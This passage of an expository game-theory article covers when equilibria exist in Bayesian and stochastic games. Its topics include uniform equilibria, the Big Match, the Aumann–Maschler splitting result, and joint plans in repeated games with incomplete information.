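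This result depends on applying the tolerance to every type separately. If a player only needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff on average, before learning the type, then a few types can make large mistakes. For example, suppose every type whose sequence begins with ten $+1$s always plays L. All other types look along their sequence for the next run of ten $+1$s and count back from there, matching or reversing at each toss. Fewer than one type in a thousand then plays a wrong action, and using longer runs makes this proportion arbitrarily small.

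Some games do not meet even this weaker standard. In *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*, Simon and Tomkowicz (2017) describe a three-player game with payoffs in the hundreds where, under any measurable strategies, at least one player can gain 1/1000 or more on average by deviating. The game does have non-measurable equilibria, so they describe it as a game with equilibria but no equilibrium payoff.

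In the coin-toss game, the current state and action determine the next state exactly. Many economic models add noise, so that the next state always has a density relative to one fixed distribution. This noise guarantees approximate stationary equilibria, but exact ones may still not exist. Levy's second example was meant to show this, but McLennan found an error in it. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*, replaced it with an eight-player game whose state drifts from 0 towards 1. The payoffs contain a function as jagged as the path of a randomly moving particle. The players' expected future payoffs are averages over later states, so they are too smooth to follow it. In a stationary equilibrium, this mismatch would push two players' future payoffs away from zero as the state approached 1, where they must be zero. The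 game therefore has no stationary equilibrium for any discount factor.

### Conditions that restore existence

The best-known condition, from Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber in 1985, is that the joint distribution of types is absolutely continuous. This means that any set of type combinations with probability zero under independent draws also has probability zero in the game. Suppose the first player's type is drawn from a continuous distribution. If the second player's type always equals the first's, the condition fails, because independent draws almost never coincide. If the second type is the first plus normally distributed noise, the condition holds. One can then treat the types as independent and multiply the payoffs by a correction, so that a pair that is twice as likely as under independence counts double. In Hellman's game the condition fails because each player's type narrows the other's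 down to a few possibilities out of a continuum.

The condition always holds if only one player has private information, however many types that player has. The one-stage counterexamples violate it because several players each have a continuum of types, and those types depend too strongly on one another.

Approximate equilibria can exist even when the players' information is closely tied. Jacobovic and Solan (2024), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, study games in which the players can be ranked so that each knows everything the next one knows. With $n$ players, the first $n$ levels of the hierarchy of beliefs then determine all the others, and finitely many cases can approximate those $n$ levels. This gives an equilibrium that is approximate on average over types, and for every type if there are finitely many actions and payoffs. It is not known whether the average version extends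 to games with many stages. That matters here because private signals break the ranking, and so does the buyer's knowledge of its own inspections.

*Bayesian games with a continuum of states* (Hellman and Levy, 2017) gives a condition for an equilibrium to exist in games where each type considers at most countably many states possible. Two states are in the same class if a chain of "I think that you may think that..." leads from one to the other. Each class in Hellman's game has an equilibrium, because we can fix one type's action arbitrarily and work out the rest. The difficulty is choosing these equilibria in a measurable way across uncountably many classes. An equilibrium exists if each class can be given its own number in a measurable way, and otherwise some game with the same classes has none.

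These results concern a continuum of types. A continuum of actions can also prevent an equilibrium from existing when players learn about each other's actions through signals. Greinecker and colleagues give an example in which Ann picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 while Bob secretly picks $b$, either 0 or 1. Ann then sees the product $ab$ and guesses $b$. She loses $a$ whatever she guesses, and if she guesses wrong she loses another 1 and Bob gains 1. Any positive $a$ reveals Bob's choice, so a smaller positive number is always better for her. At $a = 0$ she learns nothing, and Bob can make her guess wrong half the time, so a small positive $a$ is better. There is no Nash equilibrium, but there is an approximate one in which Ann picks $a = 0.01$ and guesses correctly.

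The cause is that Ann's information jumps from none at a payment of zero to complete at any positive payment. Greinecker and colleagues rule out such jumps by requiring signals to have densities, relative to a fixed distribution, that vary continuously with the actions and stay within an integrable bound. They prove that under this condition, with compact sets of actions and continuous payoffs, a sequential equilibrium exists in measurable strategies. For example, if Ann saw $ab$ plus a normally distributed error, a tiny payment would give her very little information, and an equilibrium would exist. Their proof resembles the one for finite games but uses fixed-point theorems for infinite-dimensional spaces in place of Nash's. The theorem also covers games in which an informed player has a continuum of types, provided there are finitely many actions and later signals. The condition excludes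 games in which players see exactly which of a continuum of actions the others chose.

In 2020, Roger Myerson and Philip Reny took a different approach for a class of games where such jumps can occur. They keep the limit of the outcomes even when no strategies produce it. In Ann's game, for example, as her payment shrinks to zero, play approaches an outcome in which she pays nothing and still guesses correctly every time. Greinecker and colleagues object that the limits may be probability distributions that nobody can construct explicitly, which makes the solution hard to use.

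Fabbri and Moroni (2024), in *Dynamic Games with Noisy Informational Asymmetries*, extend Milgrom and Weber's condition to dynamic games in which each player's private information includes some noise of its own. They prove that equilibria robust to small mistakes exist, and that stationary equilibria exist. Levy and McLennan's game shows that noise in a state everybody sees does not guarantee a stationary equilibrium.

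## What is a uniform equilibrium, and what does it promise?

Finite games with discounting always have an equilibrium, but its strategies depend on the discount rate. A player who does not know how patient the other is, or when the game will end, needs one strategy that works for every long horizon. A uniform equilibrium consists of such strategies. Game theorists first developed the idea for games in which everyone sees the state and all past actions, and the main existence theorems concern those games.

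### The definitions

In a zero-sum game, let $\gamma_n(\sigma,\tau)$ be player 1's expected average payoff over $n$ stages. A number $v$ is the uniform value if for every $\varepsilon>0$ there are strategies $\sigma_\varepsilon$ and $\tau_\varepsilon$ and a horizon $N_\varepsilon$ such that

$$\gamma_n(\sigma_\varepsilon,\tau)\ge v-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma_n(\sigma,\tau_\varepsilon)\le v+\varepsilon$$

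for all $\sigma$, all $\tau$ and all $n\ge N_\varepsilon$. Each player chooses a strategy first, and $n$ comes afterwards. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, contrasts this with mere convergence of the $n$-stage values. Those values may settle down to $v$ while the strategy that secures them changes with every $n$, which is no help to a player who does not know $n$.

For general-sum games, a vector of payoffs $v$ is a uniform equilibrium payoff if for every $\varepsilon>0$ there are a strategy profile $\sigma_\varepsilon$ and a horizon $N_\varepsilon$ such that

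$$\gamma^i_n(\sigma_\varepsilon)\ge v^i-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma^i_n(\tau^i,\sigma_\varepsilon^{-i})\le v^i+\varepsilon$$

for every player $i$, every deviation $\tau^i$ and every $n\ge N_\varepsilon$. Deviating therefore gains a player at most $2\varepsilon$, and the payoffs stay within $\varepsilon$ of $v$ however long the game lasts. The strategies may change with $\varepsilon$, but $v$ may not.

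Suppose two players choose between cooperating and defecting at every stage. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. Both follow the rule "cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever". A player who deviates gains at most 1 point in total, and only by defecting at the last stage, so the average gain per stage in an $n$-stage game is at most $1/n$. The rule is therefore a 0.01-equilibrium of every game with at least 100 stages, and $(2,2)$ is a uniform equilibrium payoff. Yet if the players know when the game ends, they defect throughout in every exact equilibrium.

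The definition is stated only for $n$-stage games, but it also covers patient players who discount future payoffs. A discounted payoff is a weighted average of the mean payoffs over different horizons, and when $\lambda = 0.001$, horizons below 100 stages get less than 0.5% of the weight. A strategy that secures $v-\varepsilon$ in every game of 100 stages or more therefore secures nearly as much for a player with this discount rate. The players' discount rates may also differ, because the definition bounds each player's payoffs separately.

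This generality requires disregarding small gains and early stages. Even a single decision-maker may have no strategy that is exactly optimal in every long $n$-stage problem, because changing course just before the end can raise the payoff. The two players above could also defect for the first 1,000 stages and cooperate afterwards. That would still support $(2,2)$, although the average payoff would not come within 0.01 of 2 until stage 100,000.

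### The Big Match

In 1957 Dean Gillette published a small zero-sum game, now known as the Big Match, that shows how hard it can be to do well at all long horizons. At each stage player 1 stops or waits, and player 2 picks L or R. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Player 2 picks L | Player 2 picks R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops** | 1 now and at every later stage | 0 now and at every later stage |
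| **Player 1 waits** | 0, and the game goes on | 1, and the game goes on |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every stage. If player 1 knows the number of stages $n$, they can also secure 1/2 by choosing with equal probability among $n+1$ plans, which are to stop at one of the $n$ stages or never stop. If player 2 picks L at stage $t$, the plan that stops there earns $n-t+1$ points. If player 2 picks R, each of the $n-t+1$ plans still waiting after stage $t$ earns 1 point at that stage. The total over all plans is therefore $n(n+1)/2$ whatever player 2 does, and the average per plan and stage is exactly 1/2.

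Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2018), in *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*, describe the same strategy as stopping with probability $1/(k+1)$ when $k$ stages remain. The stopping probability depends on $n$ at every stage, so no single strategy secures exactly 1/2 at every horizon. Using the wrong $n$ can leave player 1 with almost nothing. If player 1 uses the 100-stage strategy and then waits, but the game lasts 10,000 stages, player 2 can pick R for 100 stages and L afterwards. Player 1 then earns an expected total of 50 points, or 0.005 per stage.

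In the discounted game, player 1 secures 1/2 by stopping with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ at every stage. This probability goes to zero with $\lambda$, so in the limit player 1 never stops. Player 2 can then hold player 1's payoff to 0 by always picking L. So taking limits of strategies, which proves existence for a fixed discount rate, does not work for uniform values.

A Markov strategy, whose action depends only on the current state and the stage number, cannot do better in the long run. In the Big Match, such a strategy fixes in advance the probability of stopping at each stage. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a stage $s$ after which player 1 stops with probability less than $\varepsilon$. Player 2 picks R up to stage $s$ and L from then on. Payoffs after stage $s$ are then 0 if player 1 stops by stage $s$ or never stops. They can be positive only if player 1 stops after stage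 $s$, which has probability below $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ small enough and the game long enough, the expected average payoff is therefore below any given positive number.

This argument relies on player 2 switching from R to L. If player 2 must instead mix L and R in the same proportion at every stage, player 1 can toss a fair coin once to decide whether to stop immediately or never stop, which gives an expected payoff of exactly 1/2. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) shows that such a simple strategy is not always enough in other games.

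*Playing against a stationary opponent* analyzes a variant in which player 2 has one extra action. In that game, no Markov strategy comes close to the value for all small discount rates, but a strategy with two internal modes attains it.

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy for the original game in 1968. Player 1 fixes a whole number $M$ and keeps count of $m$, the number of times player 2 has picked R minus the number of times player 2 has picked L. At each stage, player 1 stops with probability

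$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

With $M=9$, player 1 stops with probability 1/100 at the start. This probability falls to 1/400 once player 2 has picked R 10 more times than L, and rises to 1 once player 2 has picked L 9 more times than R. Player 1 has little reason to stop while player 2 picks R, because player 1 is earning points. When player 2 picks L, player 1 earns nothing but would win the game by stopping.

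This strategy's guarantee can be measured by a score that is 1/2 while player 1 is waiting, 1 after player 1 stops on L and 0 after player 1 stops on R. The expected score is always at least $M/(2(M+1))$, which is 0.45 for $M=9$. The proof is by induction on the number of stages, illustrated here for $M=9$. If player 2 starts with L, player 1 stops and scores 1 with probability 0.01, and otherwise continues as if $M$ were 8, which guarantees $8/18$, so the expected score is at least $0.01 + 0.99 \times 8/18 = 0.45$. If player 2 starts with R, player 1 stops and scores 0 with probability 0.01, and otherwise continues as if $M$ were 10, which guarantees $10/22$, so the expected score is at least $0.99 \times 10/22 = 0.45$.

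The actual payoffs can lag behind this score, but not by much. L is never ahead by more than $M$ while player 1 is waiting, so player 1 has earned at least half a point per stage, less $M/2$ points overall. Renault's version of the proof therefore gives an average of at least

$$\frac{M}{2(M+1)} - \frac{M}{2n}$$

over $n$ stages, whatever player 2 does. As $M$ can be as large as player 1 likes, the uniform value is 1/2. For $M=9$ the bound is 0.405 after 100 stages and 0.4455 after 1,000.

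The strategy depends on history even though the rest of the game looks the same after any history of waiting, which seems to violate the principle that sunk costs should not matter. Neyman explains that the strategy has to perform well at many horizons at once. After a run of Rs, the average is already good for horizons that end soon, so player 1 can focus on the long ones. After a run of Ls, the average is poor for horizons that end soon, and player 1 has to take more risk to raise it.

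### Where existence is proved

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that a uniform value exists in any finite zero-sum stochastic game whose players see the state and the actions. Their strategy generalizes the idea behind the Big Match. Player 1 pretends to have a discount rate $\lambda_t$, plays the optimal strategy for that rate at the current state, and then adjusts the rate. The rate falls after a payoff that compares well with the value of the game, making player 1 more patient, and rises after a poor one. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy fits this description, since stopping with probability 1/100 is optimal for a discount rate of 1/99, and stopping with probability 1/400 is optimal for 1/399.

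Constantly changing the rate would hurt player 1 if the discounted values jumped around as $\lambda$ went to zero, but Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg had shown in 1976 that they do not. For small $\lambda$, the value is a power series in some root of $\lambda$, as in one of Renault's examples, where it is $1/(1+\sqrt{\lambda})$. The total change in value along any decreasing sequence of rates is therefore finite. Mertens and Neyman used this to show that player 1's prospects do not worsen on average, apart from a small loss.

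General-sum games are harder. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player stochastic game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Eilon Solan had proved the same in 1999 for three-player absorbing games, in which the state can change only once. Neyman's list of solved cases also includes games with any number of players in which only one player moves at a time. It is still unknown whether every finite game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Such a payoff always exists if a mediator may send the players private messages during play.

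*Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) shows that an equilibrium exists in another class of games with any number of players. In these games, nobody earns anything until the game ends, and then everyone receives a positive payoff that depends on the final actions. The average payoff never falls as the horizon grows, so an equilibrium of the infinite game is also a uniform equilibrium.

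Their condition concerns the safe combinations of actions, meaning those that certainly keep the game going. Two safe combinations are linked if they differ in only one player's action, and these links sort the safe combinations into connected groups. A group is rectangular if it contains every combination of the actions that appear in it. For example, if two players can each push or hold and the game can end only when both push, the three safe combinations form one group, which is not rectangular because it lacks the combination in which both push. The theorem is that a uniform equilibrium payoff exists if no group is rectangular.

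In a group that is not rectangular, there is always a way to end the game that needs several players to act at once. This makes cheating easier to detect. If two players each push with probability 0.01 at each stage, they push together about once in 10,000 stages. By then each has pushed about 100 times, so the others can check the frequencies and punish a player who pushes too rarely. When one player can end the game alone, a single move ends it, so the others have no frequency to check. The equilibrium must then leave that player nearly indifferent about ending the game.

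The theorem does not cover a game in which any player can quit at any time and play continues only while nobody does, because its single safe combination counts as a rectangle. The newest result concerns a wider family of such games, where payoffs may also depend on the date and on chance events that all players see. Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, proved in November 2026 that every three-player game in this family has an epsilon-equilibrium. They proved the same for four or more players if the shared observations never run out of randomness, as when everyone sees a fair coin toss at every stage. The players can then use the tosses to coordinate on who should stop next and with what probability. Without that condition, the case of four or more players is open.

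### Errors about time preferences

Neyman's 2026 theorem connects uniform equilibrium with robustness to mistakes about how players value the future. A player's time preferences are a list of stage weights that add up to 1 and never increase from one stage to the next. The distance between two lists is the largest difference between their weights at any one stage. A game has robust equilibria if, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a $\delta$ such that, for any set of time preferences within $\delta$ of one another, a single strategy profile is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for all of them, with payoffs that vary by at most $\varepsilon$.

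By the theorem, a game with finitely many states has robust equilibria if and only if it has a uniform equilibrium payoff. To see why robust equilibria imply a uniform equilibrium payoff, note that averages over 1,000 stages and over a million stages put a weight of at most 0.001 on each stage, as do all discounted payoffs with $\lambda \le 0.001$. These payoffs therefore all count as close, and a robust equilibrium for this set has to work at all those horizons. In the other direction, the players can treat the early stages as a finite game, work backwards through it, and play the uniform equilibrium once the remaining weights are small.

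Exact equilibria would not have this stability. Suppose a single decision-maker has two options: one gives 1 point now and nothing later, and the other gives nothing now and 1 point at every later stage. The best choice switches when the weight on the first stage passes 1/2. Near that weight, both options are almost equally good, so an approximately optimal strategy need not switch.

The theorem also shows why the open multiplayer problem matters in practice. If some finite game with three or more players has no uniform equilibrium payoff, even tiny errors about the players' patience in that game can undermine every approximate equilibrium or substantially change its payoffs.

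### How tractable is it?

A uniform equilibrium does not depend on the exact horizon or discount rate, which can make the strategies simpler. In the Big Match, one rule with a running count replaces a different strategy for every $n$. The rule needs memory, and the amount depends on who can see it. Hansen and colleagues (2018) show that two memory states are enough if player 1 also knows the stage number, updates the memory at random and keeps it private. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) shows that any finite memory is worthless in the Big Match if the opponent can see it. In every finite zero-sum stochastic game, a public memory whose size grows like the logarithm of the number of stages is enough.

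The definition gives no guarantee for short games. For $M=9$, Blackwell and Ferguson's bound is zero or negative for the first 10 stages. Player 1 can get within 0.01 of the value by taking $M=99$, but the bound guarantees this only after 9,900 stages. A player who expects a game of 50 stages is better off solving the 50-stage game. The problem of choosing among equilibria also remains, since both $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ are uniform equilibrium payoffs of the cooperation game.

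A more basic problem is that a uniform value may not exist even when every discounted game has a value and optimal strategies. In one of Renault's examples, payoffs are 0 in one state and 1 in the other. Player 1 chooses how fast to leave the first state and player 2 how fast to leave the second, but leaving faster increases the risk of getting stuck in that state for ever. The best speed is close to $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Player 2 may choose any speed up to 1/2, but player 1 only 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. For small $\lambda$, the value is close to 1/2 when $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is one of player 1's speeds, but no higher than about 4/9 when $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is midway between two of them on a logarithmic scale, such as 1/8 or 1/32. The discounted values therefore do not converge as $\lambda$ tends to 0, so there is no uniform value.

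That game has infinitely many actions, so the Mertens–Neyman theorem does not cover it. Hidden information can have the same effect in a finite game. Sorin's *"Big Match" with Lack of Information on one Side (Part I)* studies versions of the Big Match in which one player has information that the other lacks. In these games the $n$-stage values still converge, but the uniform value may not exist.

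## How does a uniform equilibrium work when one player's type is hidden?

Sorin's games combine hidden information with a move that ends the game. When no move can end or otherwise change the game and both players see each other's actions, a zero-sum game with one hidden type always has a uniform value. Aumann and Maschler proved this in the 1960s, and their formula for the value also determines how much the informed player should reveal.

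In their model, chance picks one of finitely many payoff tables, with probabilities that both players know, and only the informed player learns which one. The same table is used at every stage. The informed player picks a row, the uninformed player picks a column, and the informed player wins the corresponding entry from the uninformed player. Both see the row and the column, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs, which could reveal the table.

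### Hiding, revealing and something in between

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, works through two small games of this kind. In both, the type is red or blue with probability 1/2 each. The tables of game A are

$$G^{\text{red}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{\text{blue}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the game lasted one stage, the informed player would play Top when red and Bottom when blue, and earn 1/2 on average against either column. In a longer game, the uninformed player would infer the type from the row and, from the second stage on, choose the column that contains only zeros.

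The informed player can instead ignore the type. If $p$ is the belief in red, the game is then equivalent to playing the average table, which has $p$ in the top left corner, $1-p$ in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. In game A, the value of this table is $u(p)=p(1-p)$, so when $p=1/2$ the informed player secures 1/4 by tossing a coin at every stage. No strategy secures more in the long run.

The tables of game B are

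$$G^{\text{red}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{\text{blue}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the average table, Left costs the uninformed player $4p$ and Middle costs $4(1-p)$, whatever the row. Right costs $4p-2$ against Top and $2-4p$ against Bottom. It follows that

$$u(p)=\min\{4p,\;4(1-p),\;|4p-2|\}.$$

This function is 0 at beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1, and peaks at 1 at beliefs 1/4 and 3/4. At the prior of 1/2, the informed player earns nothing by hiding the type, because the uninformed player loses nothing by playing Right. The informed player also earns nothing after the first stage by revealing it, since the uninformed player then picks Middle against red and Left against blue.

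The informed player does better with a lottery held once, before play begins. A red type chooses Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4. A blue type chooses Top with probability 1/4 and Bottom with probability 3/4. Either type then plays the chosen row for ever. Each row comes up half the time, and by Bayes' rule Top moves the belief in red to 3/4 and Bottom moves it to 1/4. After Top, the average table is

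$$\tfrac34 G^{\text{red}}+\tfrac14 G^{\text{blue}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&1\\3&1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

so Top earns at least 1 against every column. The case of Bottom is the mirror image. The informed player therefore secures 1 per stage, because at a belief of 3/4 or 1/4 Right is no longer a free hedge.

### The Aumann–Maschler theorem

The lottery in game B comes from applying Bayes' rule backwards. Suppose the prior $p$ is an average of some other beliefs $p_s$, with weights $\lambda_s$. If type $k$ sends message $s$ with probability

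$$\frac{\lambda_s\,p_s^k}{p^k},$$

then message $s$ occurs with probability $\lambda_s$ and moves the belief to $p_s$. In game B, for example, red chooses Top with probability $\frac12\cdot\frac34 / \frac12=\frac34$. This result is the splitting lemma. The informed player can spread the belief over any set of points that average to the prior, and over no others, since Bayes' rule always preserves the average.

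After such a split, the informed player can ignore the type and earn $u(p_s)$ at every later stage. The best average over all possible splits is the smallest concave function that lies on or above $u$, written $\operatorname{cav}u$. With two types, it looks like a string stretched over the graph of $u$. In game A, $u$ is already concave, so $\operatorname{cav}u=u$ and the informed player reveals nothing. In game B, $\operatorname{cav}u$ equals 1 between the two peaks of $u$. In a third game of Renault's, each type has one row that never loses and one that sometimes loses 1. There $u(p)=-p(1-p)$, so $\operatorname{cav}u$ is 0 everywhere and full revelation is optimal.

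By the Aumann–Maschler theorem, the uniform value equals $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$. The informed player can secure this much by splitting. To see why the informed player cannot earn more, suppose the uninformed player knows the informed player's strategy and always plays the best column, or mixture of columns, for the current belief $p_t$. The informed player then earns at most $u(p_t)$ at any stage where their action does not depend on the type. If it does, they can earn more, but the action also changes the belief. The extra gain is at most $M$ times the expected change in the belief, where $M$ is the largest payoff in absolute value.

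The belief has limited room to move. Today's belief is always the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs. For such a process, the expected squares of all the changes add up to at most $p(1-p)$ for a type with prior $p$. Over $T$ stages, the average change is therefore at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}$. Since the beliefs at every stage average to the prior, the average of $u(p_t)$ cannot exceed $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$. Together these facts bound the value of the $T$-stage game:

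$$v_T(p)\le \operatorname{cav}u(p)+\frac{M}{\sqrt T}\sum_k\sqrt{p^k(1-p^k)}.$$

For game A the right-hand side is $\frac14+1/\sqrt T$, which is 0.35 for 100 stages and 0.26 for 10,000.

### How the uninformed player defends

This argument gives the uninformed player a good reply to each strategy of the informed player. A uniform value requires one strategy that works against all of them. The uninformed player's strategy therefore cannot rely on the belief, because the belief depends on the informed player's strategy. David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability provides such a strategy.

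The uninformed player first sets a target for each type. With two types, the targets come from a line that touches $\operatorname{cav}u$ at the prior and never goes below it. The line's height at $p=1$ is the target for red, and its height at $p=0$ is the target for blue. The line is flat in both games, so both targets are 1/4 in game A and 1 in game B.

The uninformed player tracks the average payoff per stage that the informed player would have earned so far if red, and the same average if blue. The observed actions are enough to compute both. If neither average exceeds its target, the uninformed player can choose any column. Otherwise, the uninformed player acts as if each type's probability were proportional to the amount by which its average exceeds its target. If the red average in game B is 1.3 and the blue average is 0.6, for example, only red exceeds its target, so the uninformed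 player acts as if the type were certainly red and picks Middle, which gives red a payoff of zero.

Because the line lies above $u$, each such stage moves the averages back towards the targets in expectation. After $T$ stages, their expected distance from the targets is at most $2M/\sqrt T$, where $M$ is now the greatest length of a payoff pair. In game B the bound is $8/\sqrt T$, or 0.08 after 10,000 stages. So one strategy holds both types to their targets in every long game, and the uninformed player never has to work out which type the other player is.

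The theorem also covers unobserved actions if $u$ is redefined to allow only play whose signals reveal nothing about the hidden type. It does not extend to games where both players have hidden types. Renault gives an example, due to Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, in which the most player 1 can guarantee is $-1/4$, while the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to is 0. The game therefore has no uniform value, although its $n$-stage values converge.

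A second uninformed player causes a different problem. In Pahl (2023), *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games*, the informed player plays two zero-sum games at once, each against a different opponent. Both opponents watch both games, so a message meant for one also informs the other. The informed player's equilibrium payoff is at most the sum of the two games' separate values, and in some games no equilibrium reaches that sum.

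### Joint plans

In a general-sum game, the informed player may want to share information, and the uninformed player may want to reward that. In 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns described a simple form of equilibrium for this case, called a joint plan. The informed player uses its actions in the first few stages to send a message. The players then follow a pattern of play agreed for that message, and punish anyone who visibly departs from it.

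The following game simplifies an example from Hart (1982), *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. An adviser knows whether red or blue is correct, and a client, who gives each colour probability 1/2, places a bet at every stage without learning the results. The adviser's actions serve only as messages. The adviser loses 1 whenever the client makes a large bet and otherwise gets 0. The client's payoffs are:

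| Client's choice | If red is correct | If blue is correct |
|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0 | 0 |
| Small bet on red | 4 | −5 |
| Small bet on blue | −5 | 4 |
| Large bet on red | 6 | −9 |
| Large bet on blue | −9 | 6 |

Let $p$ be the probability the client assigns to red. A small bet on red is worth $9p-5$ and a large one $15p-9$, so the small bet is better than no bet when $p > 5/9$, and the large bet is better than the small one when $p > 2/3$. Without a message, the client does not bet and both players get 0. If the adviser reveals everything, the client makes a large bet, and at every stage the client earns 6 and the adviser loses 1.

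Suppose instead that the adviser names the correct colour with probability 2/3 and the wrong one otherwise. The client's belief in the named colour rises to 2/3, at which a small bet and a large bet are both worth 1. The client makes the small bet and earns 1, and the adviser loses nothing.

A joint plan must meet two conditions to be an equilibrium. One is individual rationality, which means that no player gets less than the other could hold them to by way of punishment. For the uninformed player, the bound at belief $p_s$ is $\operatorname{vex}v(p_s)$. Here $v(p)$ is what the uninformed player can secure when the informed player ignores the type, and $\operatorname{vex}v$ is the largest convex function below it. This is the mirror image of $\operatorname{cav}u$, since an informed player can also use information to punish. For the informed player, let $\varphi^k$ be the payoff of type $k$.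 The requirement is that

$$\sum_k q^k\varphi^k\ge u(q)\quad\text{for every belief } q.$$

The condition must hold for every $q$ because the uninformed player does not know which type to punish. When it does, that player can use the approachability strategy to limit all types to their payoffs $\varphi^k$ simultaneously.

The other condition is incentive compatibility. Each type must earn the same from every message it sends, and must not be able to earn more from any other message. The uninformed player can't punish a false message because it looks the same as a true one, so lying must not be profitable. If both conditions hold, the plan is a uniform equilibrium, because visible deviations are punished, invisible ones gain nothing, and the few stages spent on messages have a negligible effect on the long-run average payoff.

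A joint plan can depend on empty threats. In the betting game, full disclosure is also an equilibrium if the client threatens to bet heavily for ever if the adviser stays silent. The threat is empty because a client with a belief of 1/2 would expect to lose 1.5 on each of those bets.

Even with two types, two messages may not be enough. Hart's original game also has two medium bets, which also cost the adviser 1. The adviser then avoids a loss only when the client's belief is exactly 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, and some payoffs can be reached only by using all three beliefs. A joint plan never needs more messages than the number of types plus one. If no other joint plan is better for one player without being worse for the other, it needs no more messages than there are types.

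### Why existence took almost thirty years

Sorin proved in 1983 that an equilibrium joint plan always exists when there are two types. Robert Simon, Stanisław Spież and Henryk Toruńczyk proved the same for any finite number of types in 1995.

As in the Big Match, taking limits of strategies doesn't work here. If the informed player gives the type away with probability 0.001 at each stage, they will eventually do so for certain, but if that probability is zero, they never will. The proof therefore has to find a joint plan directly, which requires several beliefs that average to the prior and a single list of payoffs, one for each type, that the informed player can receive at all of those beliefs.

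Nash's theorem depends on a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a point that a function maps to itself. A joint plan instead requires several points that surround a given point and at which a function takes the same value. The classic result of this kind is the Borsuk–Ulam theorem: any continuous function from a sphere to a plane takes the same value at some pair of opposite points.

A simplified case with three types shows how this helps. The possible beliefs then fill a triangle. Assume that the informed player's payoff is a single number that varies continuously with the belief. A straight line through the prior leaves the triangle at two points. Turning the line through 180 degrees swaps these points, so the difference between their payoffs changes sign and must be zero at some angle. At that angle, the two beliefs give the informed player the same payoff and the prior lies between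 them, so the splitting lemma provides the messages. In the real problem, payoffs are lists of numbers and each belief allows a set of such lists, so Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk had to prove a new theorem. *Equilibria in a class of games and topological results implying their existence* (Simon, Spież and Torunczyk, 2008) describes their later extension of the approach to principal–agent problems.

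The difference between the two methods matters if the early stages also count. Neyman asked in 2016 whether an equilibrium exists when a few opening stages have fixed weights and the long-run average has the remaining weight. Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk (2019) proved in *Games of Incomplete Information and Myopic Equilibria* that it does. They had first thought the answer was no, because the informed player's payoff is not a concave function of the probabilities chosen in the opening stages, and without concavity an equilibrium often fails to exist. But the uninformed player cannot see those probabilities, so if the informed player changes them, the uninformed player still interprets each action using the expected ones. An equilibrium therefore only requires that every action the informed player uses does equally well, given the belief it leads to, and that no other action does better.

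### All the equilibria

Joint plans do not produce every equilibrium payoff. *Nonzero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Hart, 1985) characterises all the equilibrium payoffs. In Hart's equilibria, the players may communicate many times, in two ways, before settling on a pattern of play that reveals nothing more.

The players can communicate in two ways. The informed player can send a message, which changes the uninformed player's belief about the type but leaves each type's expected payoff the same, because a type must be indifferent between the messages it sends. The players can also use a jointly controlled lottery, which changes the payoffs but not the belief. Suppose they want to choose between two equilibria with equal probability, and each prefers a different one. Both pick one of two actions at random at the same time, and they play one equilibrium if the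 actions match and the other if they don't. As long as one player randomises evenly, the other cannot influence the odds.

A bi-martingale is a process in which, at each step, either the belief about the hidden type or the list of the informed player's payoffs stays fixed, the other may move, and neither changes on average. By Hart's theorem, a pair of payoffs is an equilibrium outcome exactly when a bi-martingale can start from it and end at an equilibrium that reveals nothing about the type.

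The number of steps may have no limit. A geometric example by Aumann and Hart, known as the four frogs, uses pairs made up of a belief and a payoff. Suppose the process may end only at

$$(\tfrac13,0),\quad(0,\tfrac23),\quad(\tfrac23,1),\quad(1,\tfrac13).$$

No two of these end points share a coordinate, so no single step can lead to a mixture of them. The point $(\frac13,\frac13)$ can nevertheless be a starting point. Each step from there has two equally likely outcomes. A lottery leads to the end point $(\frac13,0)$ or to $(\frac13,\frac23)$. From $(\frac13,\frac23)$, a message leads to the end point $(0,\frac23)$ or to $(\frac23,\frac23)$. From $(\frac23,\frac23)$, a lottery leads to the end point $(\frac23,1)$ or to $(\frac23,\frac13)$. From $(\frac23,\frac13)$, a message leads to the end point $(1,\frac13)$ or back to the start. The process takes two steps on average, but no fixed number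 of steps is always enough.

Françoise Forges found games with the same property. No known algorithm finds all the equilibrium payoffs in Hart's general case, according to Pęski's *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting* (2014). Renault writes that Hart's characterisation has not led to a proof that equilibria exist.

### Do patient players reach the same payoffs?

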